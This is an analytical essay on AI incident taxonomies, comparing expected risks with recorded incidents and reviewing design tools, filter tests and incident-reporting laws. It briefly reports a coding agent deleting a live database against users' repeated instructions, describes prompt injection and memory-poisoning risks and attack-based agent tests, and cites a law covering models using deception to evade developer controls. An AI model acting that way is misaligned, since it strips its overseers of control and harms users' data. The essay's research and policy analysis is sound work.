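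Rao and colleagues used the 967 researcher-identified risks then in the MIT AI Risk Repository and the 869 incidents in the AIID in January 2025. MIT's researchers had already sorted the repository's risks into seven domains, and GPT-4o sorted the model-card risks and the incidents into the same seven.

| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
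| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |

Most of the risks developers described fall into two domains: bias and toxic content (44% of their risks and 27% of incidents), and failures and limitations of AI systems (37% and 24%). These domains account for just over half of all incidents, so developers' main concerns are reasonable. Socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up 18% of the risks researchers described but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues consider this foresight, because such harms are slow and rarely make the news.

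Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. In one, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The closest warning they quote from a model card is that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", which doesn't describe how someone might misuse the faces.

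The evidence that developers neglect malicious use is stronger than the evidence that they neglect misinformation. Shares have to add up to 100%, so a group that writes a lot about bias will have smaller shares for everything else. Leaving bias out of both lists closes the gap for misinformation, which rises to about 18% of both developers' risks and incidents. Malicious use rises to 7% of developers' risks and 30% of incidents, so its gap remains large.

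People who adapt an existing model often reuse its card, so a count of all 37,401 mentions of risks partly measures which cards people copied most. Removing the copies left only 2,672 cards with 3,588 distinct mentions. Rao and colleagues say they used all the mentions for the comparison, but they give the same main percentages for the 2,863 risks that remained after further cleaning. If the percentages are right for both sets, copying made little difference.

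### Three explanations for a gap

A harm's share of expected risks may differ from its share of recorded incidents for at least three reasons. Experts may have overlooked the harm, the press may under-report it, or the two shares may be based on different categories or units.

These explanations have different consequences that researchers can check. If experts overlooked a harm, the gap should remain when someone sorts the same material into different categories. If the press under-reports the harm, sources that don't depend on journalists, such as complaints or company logs, should contain more cases of it. If the categories cause the gap, it should shrink or reverse when they change.

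Privacy and security make up 12% of the risks researchers name, 8% of recorded incidents and 3% of the risks developers name. The domain covers both compromises of people's privacy and attacks on AI systems. The gap between researchers' risks and recorded incidents comes from the attacks, which make up 6% of researchers' risks but 1% of incidents. Privacy compromises make up 6% of researchers' risks and 7% of incidents. Under-reporting by victims who don't know that anyone has misused their data therefore doesn't seem to explain the researchers' higher overall figure.

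Researchers therefore name privacy about as often as it occurs in the incident record, and the difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. The whole gap comes from security, and it depends on which incidents one counts. In *RiskNet*, the dataset drawn from news, privacy makes up 5.92% of incidents and attacks on AI systems make up 9.09%. Together they make up 15%, more than the researchers' 12%, so the gap reverses with this dataset.

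Assigning each item to only one category probably misses more privacy harms among incidents than among expected risks. Rao and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose exactly one of MIT's domains, although Slattery and colleagues state that the domains are not mutually exclusive. A framework item, such as "privacy leakage", often names a single harm, but an incident usually involves several, so GPT-4o may have to leave privacy out.

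The units also differ. The researchers' percentage counts items on lists, so it rises when a topic is split into more items. A framework like AIR 2024 could add 72 privacy risks to the total, while one that treats privacy as a single problem would add one, even if privacy is equally important in both.

None of this rules out under-reporting. Percentages from the Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues collected can't settle the question, but the categories can be compared with MIT's. Two researchers found that the Reddit categories fully covered 13 of MIT's 24 subdomains, partly covered 8 and did not cover 3. The missing topics included AI welfare and the centralisation of power, which people seldom post about. Conversely, Rowe and colleagues found no MIT counterpart for complaints about products that train on users' data without proper consent. A coder could put many of these complaints under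 MIT's "compromise of privacy", but that label would not show that they concern training.

Oversight is a more plausible explanation for the low share among developers. Rao and colleagues find that share puzzling because privacy depends partly on training data and model design, which developers control. Leaving out bias narrows the gap to about 5% of developers' risks against 11% of incidents. Developers seem to be paying more attention, since the share of privacy and security risks in model cards grew sixfold between 2022 and 2024.

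Part of this gap may still arise because model cards describe a component before anyone has put it to a particular use, while incident reports describe a product in use. The developer of a face-matching model can't know that a shop will secretly use it on customers, although the card could warn against covert use. The types of system also differ. About 62% of the models on Hugging Face are language models, whereas many privacy incidents involve cameras.

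### Incidents and companies' warnings to investors

Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the company involved in each incident had warned investors about that type of risk, rather than comparing shares of two different lists. US law requires companies that sell securities to the public to describe their "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and sorted the AI risks in them into MIT's 24 subdomains. Of the 9,001 incidents they gathered, 1,901 involved a company with suitable filings both before and after the event.

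| When the company disclosed the risk type | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only after | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only before | 7 (0.4%) |
| Neither | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false chatbot answers, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and concentration of power. Privacy fell in between, as one of five risk types that companies never disclosed in 55% to 64% of incidents. For the five together, the share of incidents where the risk was never disclosed fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since then.

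These results probably overstate how well companies anticipated harm, because a vague warning is enough for a match. In 2018 Microsoft told investors that some AI products might be "controversial because of their impact on human rights, privacy, employment" or other issues, and the study counts that as disclosing a privacy risk. Two language models each classified the company's warning as describing the right kind of harm in 89 of 94 incidents that had disclosures both before and after. Nearly half of these matches relied on a general statement about AI.

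A company may also omit a warning about a harm that its managers expected, because they judged that it would cost the company little. Allmendinger and colleagues favour a similar explanation. Someone whose privacy a company violates can complain or seek compensation, which may cost the company money, whereas disinformation rarely gives any individual a claim. The study can't confirm this because it measures disclosures, not costs.

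Companies' own incidents don't seem to have prompted most new warnings. The researchers found 972 cases in which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous 12 months. About 94% of the 972 came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Companies were probably responding more to the general attention to AI than to their own incidents.

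The choice of categories affects the study's results. When the researchers replaced the 24 subdomains with MIT's seven broad domains, the share of incidents without a matching disclosure fell from 50% to 42%. For harms to society, it fell from 98% to 58%, partly because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers now counted as a warning about damage to the whole information environment. Rao and colleagues' main comparison uses the same seven domains, so it may hide similar differences.

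The matched incidents are not typical of the full set. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, often because nobody has identified an organisation behind the misuse. The study therefore provides little evidence about deepfakes made by individuals. It also excludes companies that don't file with the US regulator, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

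### Incidents involving children and safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks are standard tests that usually check whether an AI model gives harmful answers. Jiao and colleagues argue that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm to children. They base this on the main failure they identified in each of 1,331 incidents, most of them from the OECD's monitor.

| Main failure | Incidents |
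|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation or context | 779 (59%) |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 (22%) |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 (15%) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 (4%) |

One of their examples is a companion chatbot. Benchmarks often judge one answer at a time, so they can miss a child becoming dependent on the chatbot over several weeks, because every answer might be acceptable on its own. The problem may be that a company offered the product to children at all, which no test of individual answers would reveal.

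This argument is persuasive, but Jiao and colleagues didn't run a benchmark on the systems involved or check which incidents an existing benchmark might have predicted. Their categories can't substitute for such a check. In 2023, for example, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues coded the main failure as malicious use, but a simple test of whether the app refused to make nude images of real people could have exposed the danger. The percentages are also provisional, because coders agreed only moderately on each incident's main failure.

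*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% of them reduce safety to pass or fail, which ignores how severe a failure would be. It also warns that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm the model causes. Benchmark scores and incident counts are therefore hard to compare, even when they concern the same kind of harm.

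The number of privacy incidents in the children's data depends on how sexualised images are classified. Privacy is the main harm to an individual in only 75 incidents. But Jiao and colleagues put the Almendralejo images under sexualisation, which belongs to their category for dignity and identity, while Lee and colleagues would class them as exposure, a privacy risk. Counting all 316 sexualisation incidents as privacy harms would raise the total to 391, or 29% of the incidents. That is an upper estimate, because some of the images may not show a real child.

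The codebook also has categories that were not assigned to any incident, including two society-level privacy harms, exclusion and distortion. Lee and colleagues found both in a much smaller collection, so these harms do occur. Jiao and colleagues allowed only one society-level harm per incident, which may explain why neither was recorded. They discuss a likely example of exclusion, the 2023 case in which US regulators accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings after parents had asked for them to be deleted.

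### Security experts' rankings and incidents

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, publishes a top 10 for applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compares experts' rankings of 20 candidate risks with 6,639 incidents. Its authors, Kyriakos Lambros and Steve Wilson, help lead the project that produces the list.

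About 29 practitioners scored the importance of each risk. Three language models sorted the incidents, and a statistical model adjusted the counts for estimated sorting errors. Agreement between the rankings by importance and by adjusted incident count was weak, with a weighted kappa of 0.20. The 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to moderate agreement.

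| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that a model reads) | 1 | 12 |
| Persistent memory poisoning (planting harmful content in a system's stored memory) | 4 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Weaponised abuse of language models | 17 | 8 |

Lambros and Wilson suggest a different reason for each large gap. Companies defend against prompt injection, so fewer attacks succeed and become public. If so, its low incident rank may mean that the experts' warnings worked. Memory poisoning is too new to have left many records. Misinformation includes many deepfake cases that cause harm but don't involve the kind of security weakness in a language model that the experts were asked to consider.

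The measurement is weakest for the incidents closest to ethics. Only 342 of the 6,639 incidents come from the AIAAIC repository, and the rest come from databases of software vulnerabilities. Nobody checked how many of the labels on the 342 were correct, so the statistical model started by assuming that 50% were correct on average. For 16 of the 20 categories, it also assumed that the sorting had found, on average, only about 1% of relevant cases. At those averages, one recorded case would stand for roughly 50 real ones. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that misinformation's high rank depends on this poorly measured part of the data, and that a single deepfake could fit any of three categories.

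The result for privacy is more reassuring because sensitive information disclosure, the category closest to a data leak, is near the top of both rankings. The authors regard such agreement as the safest basis for action. However, the sorting put too many incidents into this category, and the incident ranking relies on a statistical correction based on labels assigned by one person.

Better data wouldn't necessarily make the two rankings agree, because the experts judged importance, while incident counts measure frequency. A rare attack that could expose millions of medical records may deserve a higher rank than a common one that reveals a few email addresses.

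### What a comparison can establish

These comparisons can show that a harm listed in a drafted taxonomy really happens. They can also reveal real harms missing from the taxonomy, but only if coders can answer "none of these". In the OWASP study, 2,394 incidents (36%) fit none of the 20 categories, mostly because they involved other kinds of AI or had nothing to do with a security weakness. Rao and colleagues required GPT-4o to put every incident in one of the seven domains, so their study couldn't reveal a missing category. Its results are therefore not evidence for or against the complaint that drafted taxonomies leave out real harms.

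Having a category for a risk doesn't guarantee that the risk gets much attention. The 2021 DeepMind taxonomy included both malicious use and misinformation, yet developers wrote little about malicious use three years later. That finding is fairly convincing because the gap is large and remains when bias is left out. The researchers' apparent emphasis on privacy is less convincing because it disappears when privacy and security are counted separately.

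The percentages can't establish whether experts overestimate or underestimate a harm. Privacy and security make up 12% of the risks researchers list and 8% of incidents, but the first figure depends partly on how finely frameworks divide the topic, and the second partly on how many other incidents the press covers. The difference therefore doesn't show that researchers exaggerate privacy and security by half.

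A fairer test would be to ask experts to forecast how many incidents will be recorded, such as how many AIID entries next year will describe a chatbot revealing one user's health information to another. Researchers could then score the forecasts, which they can't do with a list of risks. Even accurate forecasts would only show that experts can predict what gets reported. To find out whether experts can predict the harm itself, researchers would need records from the companies that run the chatbots.

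## Whether incident taxonomies help prevent harm

A category protects nobody until someone who builds a product acts on it. For an incident taxonomy to prevent harm, four things have to happen:

1. A product team sees a category, or a past incident filed under it, that is relevant to its product.
2. The team recognises that its own design carries the same risk.
3. The team changes the design.
4. The product harms fewer people than it otherwise would have.

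For example, a team adding a share button to a chatbot might read about the 370,000 Grok conversations that became visible through public links. It might realise that its own links would be open to anyone, make them private by default, and so prevent strangers from reading some users' chats.

Researchers have tested whether people can find relevant incidents, recognise risks and write plans to reduce them. None of the studies described here followed a product into use to see whether it harmed fewer people.

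### Finding a relevant incident

The AI Incident Database lists industrial product developers among its current users, and its home page suggests that it may help them avoid repeating other people's mistakes. But a developer can't read every incident report, and the most useful one may come from a different industry.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that automatically matches a product with past incidents. It compares the product with 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC repository on the wording of their descriptions and on eight features, such as the technology, the users and the type of output. For Fryda, a digital wallet that stores receipts, the tool picked an incident in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations and account details. A simpler method that compared only wording picked a dispute over the images used to train Adobe's Firefly.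 The Character.AI incident is more useful because a wallet could expose private data in the same way.

GPT-4o judged the tool's choice better than the simpler method's in 86% of 246 comparisons. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the tool, so this result partly measures how well the tool learned to match GPT-4o's judgments. One of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o on 43 of 50 pairs, which is somewhat reassuring.

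None of the eight original features described the harm. The researchers added 13 more in response to comments from 21 people who tried the tool, including the category of harm, how the failure happened, which vulnerable groups it affected and what safeguards existed. This is modest evidence that the details in incident taxonomies help people judge whether a past failure is relevant to a new product.

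The 21 participants also rated their own risk assessment plans higher on all 11 measures after using the tool. But the study had no comparison group, and people who have just spent time revising a plan would probably rate it higher whatever tool they had used.

### Recognising risks without help

*Farsight* (2024) tested whether people got better at spotting risks on their own after using an aid. The study involved 42 Google employees who write instructions for language models. Each first had 10 minutes to list the harms that an AI email summariser might cause. They then used one of three aids to assess a different product, which detected toxic text. Finally, they listed the harms that an article summariser might cause, without any aid.

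The full version of Farsight shows news reports of incidents that resemble the user's project. It also uses a language model to suggest possible uses, the people affected and the harms to them, and the user can add to these suggestions on an interactive map. A lighter version leaves out the map. The third aid was a document that combined Microsoft's questions for thinking about harm with a taxonomy of 20 harm categories.

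After using the full version of Farsight, people listed an average of 2.42 more harms than they had at the start. Those who used the lighter version listed 3.00 more, and those who used the document listed 0.14 fewer. Both versions of Farsight also supplied examples written for the product in question, so these results don't necessarily show that incidents teach people more than categories do. Some people who used the document called its taxonomy a "mental checklist", and all three aids prompted people to think more about those a product affects indirectly. Categories may work better when they come with examples.

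A longer list of harms is not necessarily better. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and neither average changed significantly. But the raters barely agreed (the average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so a change in quality would have been hard to detect. The first and final tasks also took place in the same session, so it is unknown whether the improvement lasted.

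*From Incidents to Insights* cites a 2023 study with a similar result. Undergraduates who used the AIID in a machine-learning course came away with a better understanding of AI harms and a greater sense of urgency about them. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show what the students would do when designing a product.

### The Privy study

*Privy* comes closer to testing a taxonomy built from cases. It is a tool for people who design AI products but aren't privacy experts. It guides them through a privacy impact assessment, a structured report on how a product might violate privacy and what to do about it. The assessment uses Lee and colleagues' 12 privacy risks. (Lee also led the work on Privy.)

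The user describes the product, lists ways people might use or misuse it, and works out what the AI must be able to do and what data it needs. They then choose the most relevant and severe of the 12 risks, explain how each could arise, and plan how to reduce them.

The researchers made two versions. One is a worksheet with a table of the 12 risks. The other adds suggestions from a language model, GPT-4.1, including an example of how each risk might arise in the user's product. When the user starts planning, the model generates questions instead of solutions.

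The researchers randomly assigned 12 practitioners to each version. Each participant assessed either an imaginary meeting assistant that used audio and video to write summaries or an imaginary social media feature that chose the audience for a post from instructions such as "+friends in music groups, -relatives". Participants had 25 minutes to identify three risks and 15 minutes to plan a response.

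Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version had produced them. At least two experts read each report. They used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with 3 meaning "slightly disagree" and 4 "slightly agree".

| What the experts rated | Language-model version | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risks could have a serious impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
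| The plan addresses the risks | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is a good starting point | 4.69 | 3.42 |
| The plan is tailored to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

People using the worksheet could name risks that experts considered relevant, but had more trouble deciding what to do about them. All four average scores for their plans fell below 3.5, the middle of the scale. The language-model version scored better on every measure, by about one point or more.

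Some of that advantage may come from the model's writing rather than the practitioners' understanding. Participants could put the model's risk descriptions into their reports, and some did so without changing them. Unlike the Farsight study, this one didn't ask participants to assess another product afterwards without the tool.

The practitioners were also more confident than the experts. They judged their plans effective for 56 of the 72 risks they had identified (78%), while the experts' average score for addressing the risks was 3.86 across both versions. Practitioners found the two versions about equally useful, but the experts saw a clear difference in the results. These differences are a good reason not to rely on people's ratings of their own plans, as the RiskLens study did.

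The study compares two ways of using the same 12 risks, and no group worked without the taxonomy, so it can't show how much the taxonomy helped. Participants might have found some of the risks without it, and one said they had relied on their experience of problems with other social media platforms. Another, who used the worksheet, said it had raised many points they hadn't considered, which suggests some benefit.

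A third group using an ordinary privacy assessment form would have shown what the taxonomy added. A fourth using a drafted list, such as AIR 2024, would have shown whether it mattered that Lee and colleagues built their categories from real cases. The critics of drafted taxonomies claim that this matters for prevention, but neither Privy nor Farsight tested that claim separately.

The researchers also told everyone to find three privacy risks, which made the task easier in one respect than real work, where a busy product team might never look for any. The products were imaginary, so the study did not measure harm from actual use.

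### Whether companies use public taxonomies

Even a good plan needs someone with the authority to carry it out. One participant in the Privy study said they could point out privacy risks, but leaders would decide whether to fix them or release the feature anyway. Another predicted that developers would keep such reports from their leaders because they wouldn't want to get into trouble for missing something.

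None of the company documents found from 2025 or 2026 shows product reviewers using a public incident taxonomy. The closest is Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), which describes the company's own central catalogue of dozens of risks, including privacy, security and psychosocial ones. Microsoft uses the catalogue in required risk assessments. It also uses customer feedback, incident response and outside research to work out which risks matter for which products. The company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, but that number doesn't show how often a category in the catalogue led to a different design.

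Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar process based on the company's own policies. Experts review products before launch. Staff and automated systems then monitor user feedback, logs and social media for problems.

This is only weak evidence that companies ignore public taxonomies, because they don't publish everything their reviewers consult, and an internal catalogue could borrow its categories from a public one. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a form for companies, includes "incident reports", including reports shared by other organisations, among the risk assessment methods they can tick. A tick would suggest that a company looks at incidents, but it wouldn't show which taxonomy the company uses or what it changes as a result.

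Of the 42 professionals Mengesha and colleagues interviewed, 80% said they would themselves use the paper's methods to monitor incidents, and 95% said they would use other people's results if the methods were sound. But these are intentions, and they concern tracking trends more than designing products.

Legal risk may explain part of the gap between interest and visible use. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, notes that a written record of harms can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as complaints, bug reports and model flaws, which avoid the language of harm. McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could give designers useful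 lessons, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether an incident taxonomy had prevented any harm.

Companies may also find that public records lack the detail needed to guide a repair. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used. A team can learn from a category that agents leak data, but an engineer needs to know which permission or tool allowed the leak. Companies may therefore learn more about repairs from their own incidents, though public ones may teach them more about unfamiliar risks.

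### Testing filters on past failures

Developers can also test their safeguards against past incidents, which doesn't require every designer to study a taxonomy. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AIID and other sources and found 68 chatbot failures with enough of the conversation on record. They wrote a corrected version of each conversation, bringing the dataset to 136 examples, and sorted the failures into 10 categories, including privacy violations and misinformation.

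The researchers ran these examples through 10 moderation filters, which are meant to detect harmful text. Most missed at least half of the harmful conversations, and those that caught more of them often raised many false alarms. Three general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, did better than most of the filters when given the 10 categories and the whole conversation.

The paper understates some false alarm rates. Its "false positive rate" divides false alarms by all alarms rather than by the number of harmless examples, as is usual. One filter, LLM Guard, wrongly flagged 35 of the 68 corrected conversations, which is 51%, but the paper gives 40%.

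Meta's BlenderBot told a user that a Dutch politician was a terrorist. A filter for abusive language may miss that sentence because the problem is that it is false. Another chatbot's accusations against Martin Bernklau would be hard to catch for the same reason.

The good results from general-purpose models don't prove that the taxonomy caused them. Those models saw whole conversations, while most of the filters could judge only one message or the latest exchange. The researchers also tested on the same failures they had used to build the categories, and GPT-4o judged corrected replies that it had drafted itself. Running the same model on new incidents, with and without the categories, would isolate the taxonomy's effect.

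Companies have changed their filters since then. Microsoft has broadened what its classifiers detect, made them more precise, and strengthened its defences against hostile instructions hidden in what a model reads. Google has given the AI agent in Chrome a second model that can block actions the user didn't intend. Checking actions as well as text should help prevent some leaks. But many of these changes target attacks and misuse, whereas the largest category in RealHarm was misinformation, at more than a third of incidents.

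General-purpose models have also improved greatly since 2025, so the original results probably understate how many of these failures a good filter could catch today. Finding out would require rerunning the test, preferably with more recent incidents. Le Jeune and colleagues warn, however, against treating such a small dataset as a quantitative benchmark.

### Repeated failures by AI agents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses incidents to identify missing tests. The registry contains 487 records about AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026, and separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations of what could go wrong. In 92 records, an agent failed without an attacker's involvement, and 87 of those failures had real consequences. For example, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after users had repeatedly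 told it not to make changes.

The researchers compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. In every test, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database unprompted. The tests also would not cover a leak like the Meta agent's in March 2026, which began with bad advice and involved no known attacker. Developers could use records of such incidents to write tests in which nobody attacks the agent but its instructions, permissions or data create an opportunity for mistakes.

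The registry can't show whether such tests would prevent repeated failures. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't reveal how the safeguards performed, and Kumar and colleagues say the data can't support estimates of failure rates or of how well controls work. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

### What aviation and healthcare add

Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which is a reduction in actual harm and not just an improvement in plans. But aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control also improved over those decades, so the fall alone doesn't show whether incident reporting contributed, or how much. McGregor credits much of aviation's safety record to the study of past failures but doesn't estimate its share.

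Incident reports alone can't supply that estimate. As Kumar and colleagues note, NASA states that reports in its voluntary aviation system can't show how often incidents happen or give a stable trend. Aviation researchers can measure progress because they have separate records of deaths and how far people fly. Researchers studying AI privacy have no equivalent records for most products.

Aviation also has ways to turn reports into changes. Investigators can examine flight recorders, and regulators can ground an aircraft or require airlines to modify it. Staff are more willing to report mistakes if they don't expect punishment, and McGregor argues that AI needs the same "blameless safety culture". The Privy participant who expected developers to hide their reports was describing a lack of this culture.

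McGregor's healthcare example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which collects reports of harmful reactions to drugs and can respond by requiring a new warning or seeking a drug's withdrawal. McGregor gives no figure for the harm this prevents either. The aviation and healthcare examples give good reasons to expect that reporting can help, but they do not provide an estimate of how much an AI incident taxonomy would help.

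AI incident reports can also become outdated faster than drug reports, because a drug's chemistry normally stays the same, while a developer may change a chatbot many times a year. Developers may learn little about the current version from an incident involving an old one. A good taxonomy could make old incidents more useful by recording how each failure happened, so that developers can check whether a newer system could fail in the same way.

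A company could test whether a taxonomy prevents harm by randomly assigning some product teams to use it, leaving the others with their usual review, and looking for harm in the same way across all its products. Comparing report counts from before and after adoption would be misleading, because a team that takes incidents more seriously will probably record more of them. If one user in 100,000 suffered a privacy leak and the taxonomy halved that rate, the trial would need nearly five million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and more to allow for differences between teams. The largest AI companies have enough users, but they would have to keep the detailed records of harm that McGregor says they have legal reasons to avoid.

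## Whether incident taxonomies improve the response to harm

Companies may prefer not to record harm, but a law can require them to report it. A classification can change the response to harm most directly through such a law, because the law's categories determine which incidents companies must report and which they need not.

### Which incidents the law covers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies to report any "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

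- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident but requires more serious harm in every category except breaches of rights. Both cover privacy and discrimination under their clause on rights. The list excludes near misses.

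The Act sets a deadline of 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (one that harms people in several member states), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for most other serious incidents. Within these limits, a provider (roughly, the system's developer) must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did.

The duty to report incidents falls on providers of "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include software that sorts job applications, scores people's credit or identifies people remotely from their faces. But the duty probably has little practical effect yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit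 now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The timeline gives no separate date for incident reporting, but the duty can hardly work before the rules for high-risk systems apply.

The guidance also seems unfinished. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns, and as a way to hold providers accountable. The Commission still listed this guidance as in preparation when it proposed amending the Act, and does not appear to have published a final version since.

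Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The scope of this duty is disputed. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

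American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights (its learned parameters) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
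- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last of these can require a report before anyone is hurt. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, adopts California's definition, and according to the governor's announcement, developers would have 72 hours to report. An earlier version of the Act covered only disasters on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

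### A leak and a biased hiring tool

Two examples show how much depends on these definitions: the Meta agent's leak of March 2026 and a hypothetical hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters here too, because it has its own reporting duty, whether or not AI is involved. An organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. (In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches.)

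| Reporting duty | The Meta agent's leak | The biased hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Probably not, because answering staff's technical questions is not a high-risk use | Yes, normally within 15 days, once the rules apply |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Possibly, if the agent used a covered model and the leak breached EU rights law | Possibly, if the tool used a covered model |
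| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No |
| GDPR | Yes, if it exposed data the GDPR covers and put people at risk | No, unless personal data also leaked |

The older privacy law may therefore address the leak better than any law written for AI. Its test is whether someone gained unauthorised access to personal data, which a regulator can establish without deciding whether the agent or the employee was to blame. But an incident is a breach under the GDPR only if security failed, so a company that quietly trains a model on customers' data may break other parts of the GDPR without having to notify anyone of a breach.

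The hiring tool fits the AI Act's category well, but its provider first has to notice the bias. Rejected applicants rarely see how the software ranked other people, and the provider may never see whom the employer hired. Automated monitoring misses many simpler problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A pattern of unfair rankings is probably harder to detect than a service failure, because each ranking can look reasonable on its own.

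Even when companies report incidents, the public may not learn about them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. The California and New York laws don't require public disclosure either.

### What the reporting forms ask

An incident report is more useful if it helps the recipient decide what to do next. Sidhu and colleagues compare the Commission's template with the OECD's 29 reporting criteria and a 2025 proposal from CSET. The three differ most in how they cover the cause of an incident.

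| | Cause | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause left for a final report | Severity, with a narrow focus on users |
| OECD | Direct cause or contributing factor; overreliance, misuse or human error; failures in the data, model or system | Severity, and which groups were affected, such as children, trade unions or businesses |
| CSET | Detailed categories from the start, supported by technical documents such as model cards | Severity, frequency, whether the harm can be remedied and whether people had a choice |

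The Commission's open questions suit short deadlines, since a provider may not know the cause of an incident after two weeks. But they can also lead to vague answers, such as "the model made an error", which are of little use to a regulator. Under the OECD's categories, Microsoft, for example, would be under more pressure to say whether Copilot's false accusations against Martin Bernklau came from its data, its model or another part of the system, which outsiders could only guess.

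With its focus on users, the Commission could miss the main victims of the hiring tool when assessing impact. The employer is the user, but the tool harms applicants, who may not know it exists. The same problem would affect many generative AI incidents, since Li and colleagues found that most of the harm fell on people who had not chosen to use the system. The OECD's form has a place to record these people. Answering CSET's question about choice would also record that applicants can't easily refuse to be ranked.

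CSET's proposal would also make companies report near misses. That would give regulators more chances to act before anyone is harmed, but also many more reports to read.

### The records needed to establish a cause

A detailed form is of little use if nobody kept the evidence. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan identify what investigators would need. They divide the causes of an incident into system factors, such as training data or the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the tools an agent can use or a malicious web page; and "cognitive errors", such as overlooking or misreading information. By "cognitive errors" they mean observable mistakes, without assuming that agents think like people. One kind of cause can lead to another, so an incident may involve all three.

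To test possible causes, investigators need three kinds of record:

- **Activity logs:** what the agent received, its written reasoning, its actions and its answers.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version, how the developer trained it and what had recently changed. Investigators may also need access to the system to reproduce the failure.
- **Tool information:** which tools the agent had, what permissions came with them, and any errors they returned.

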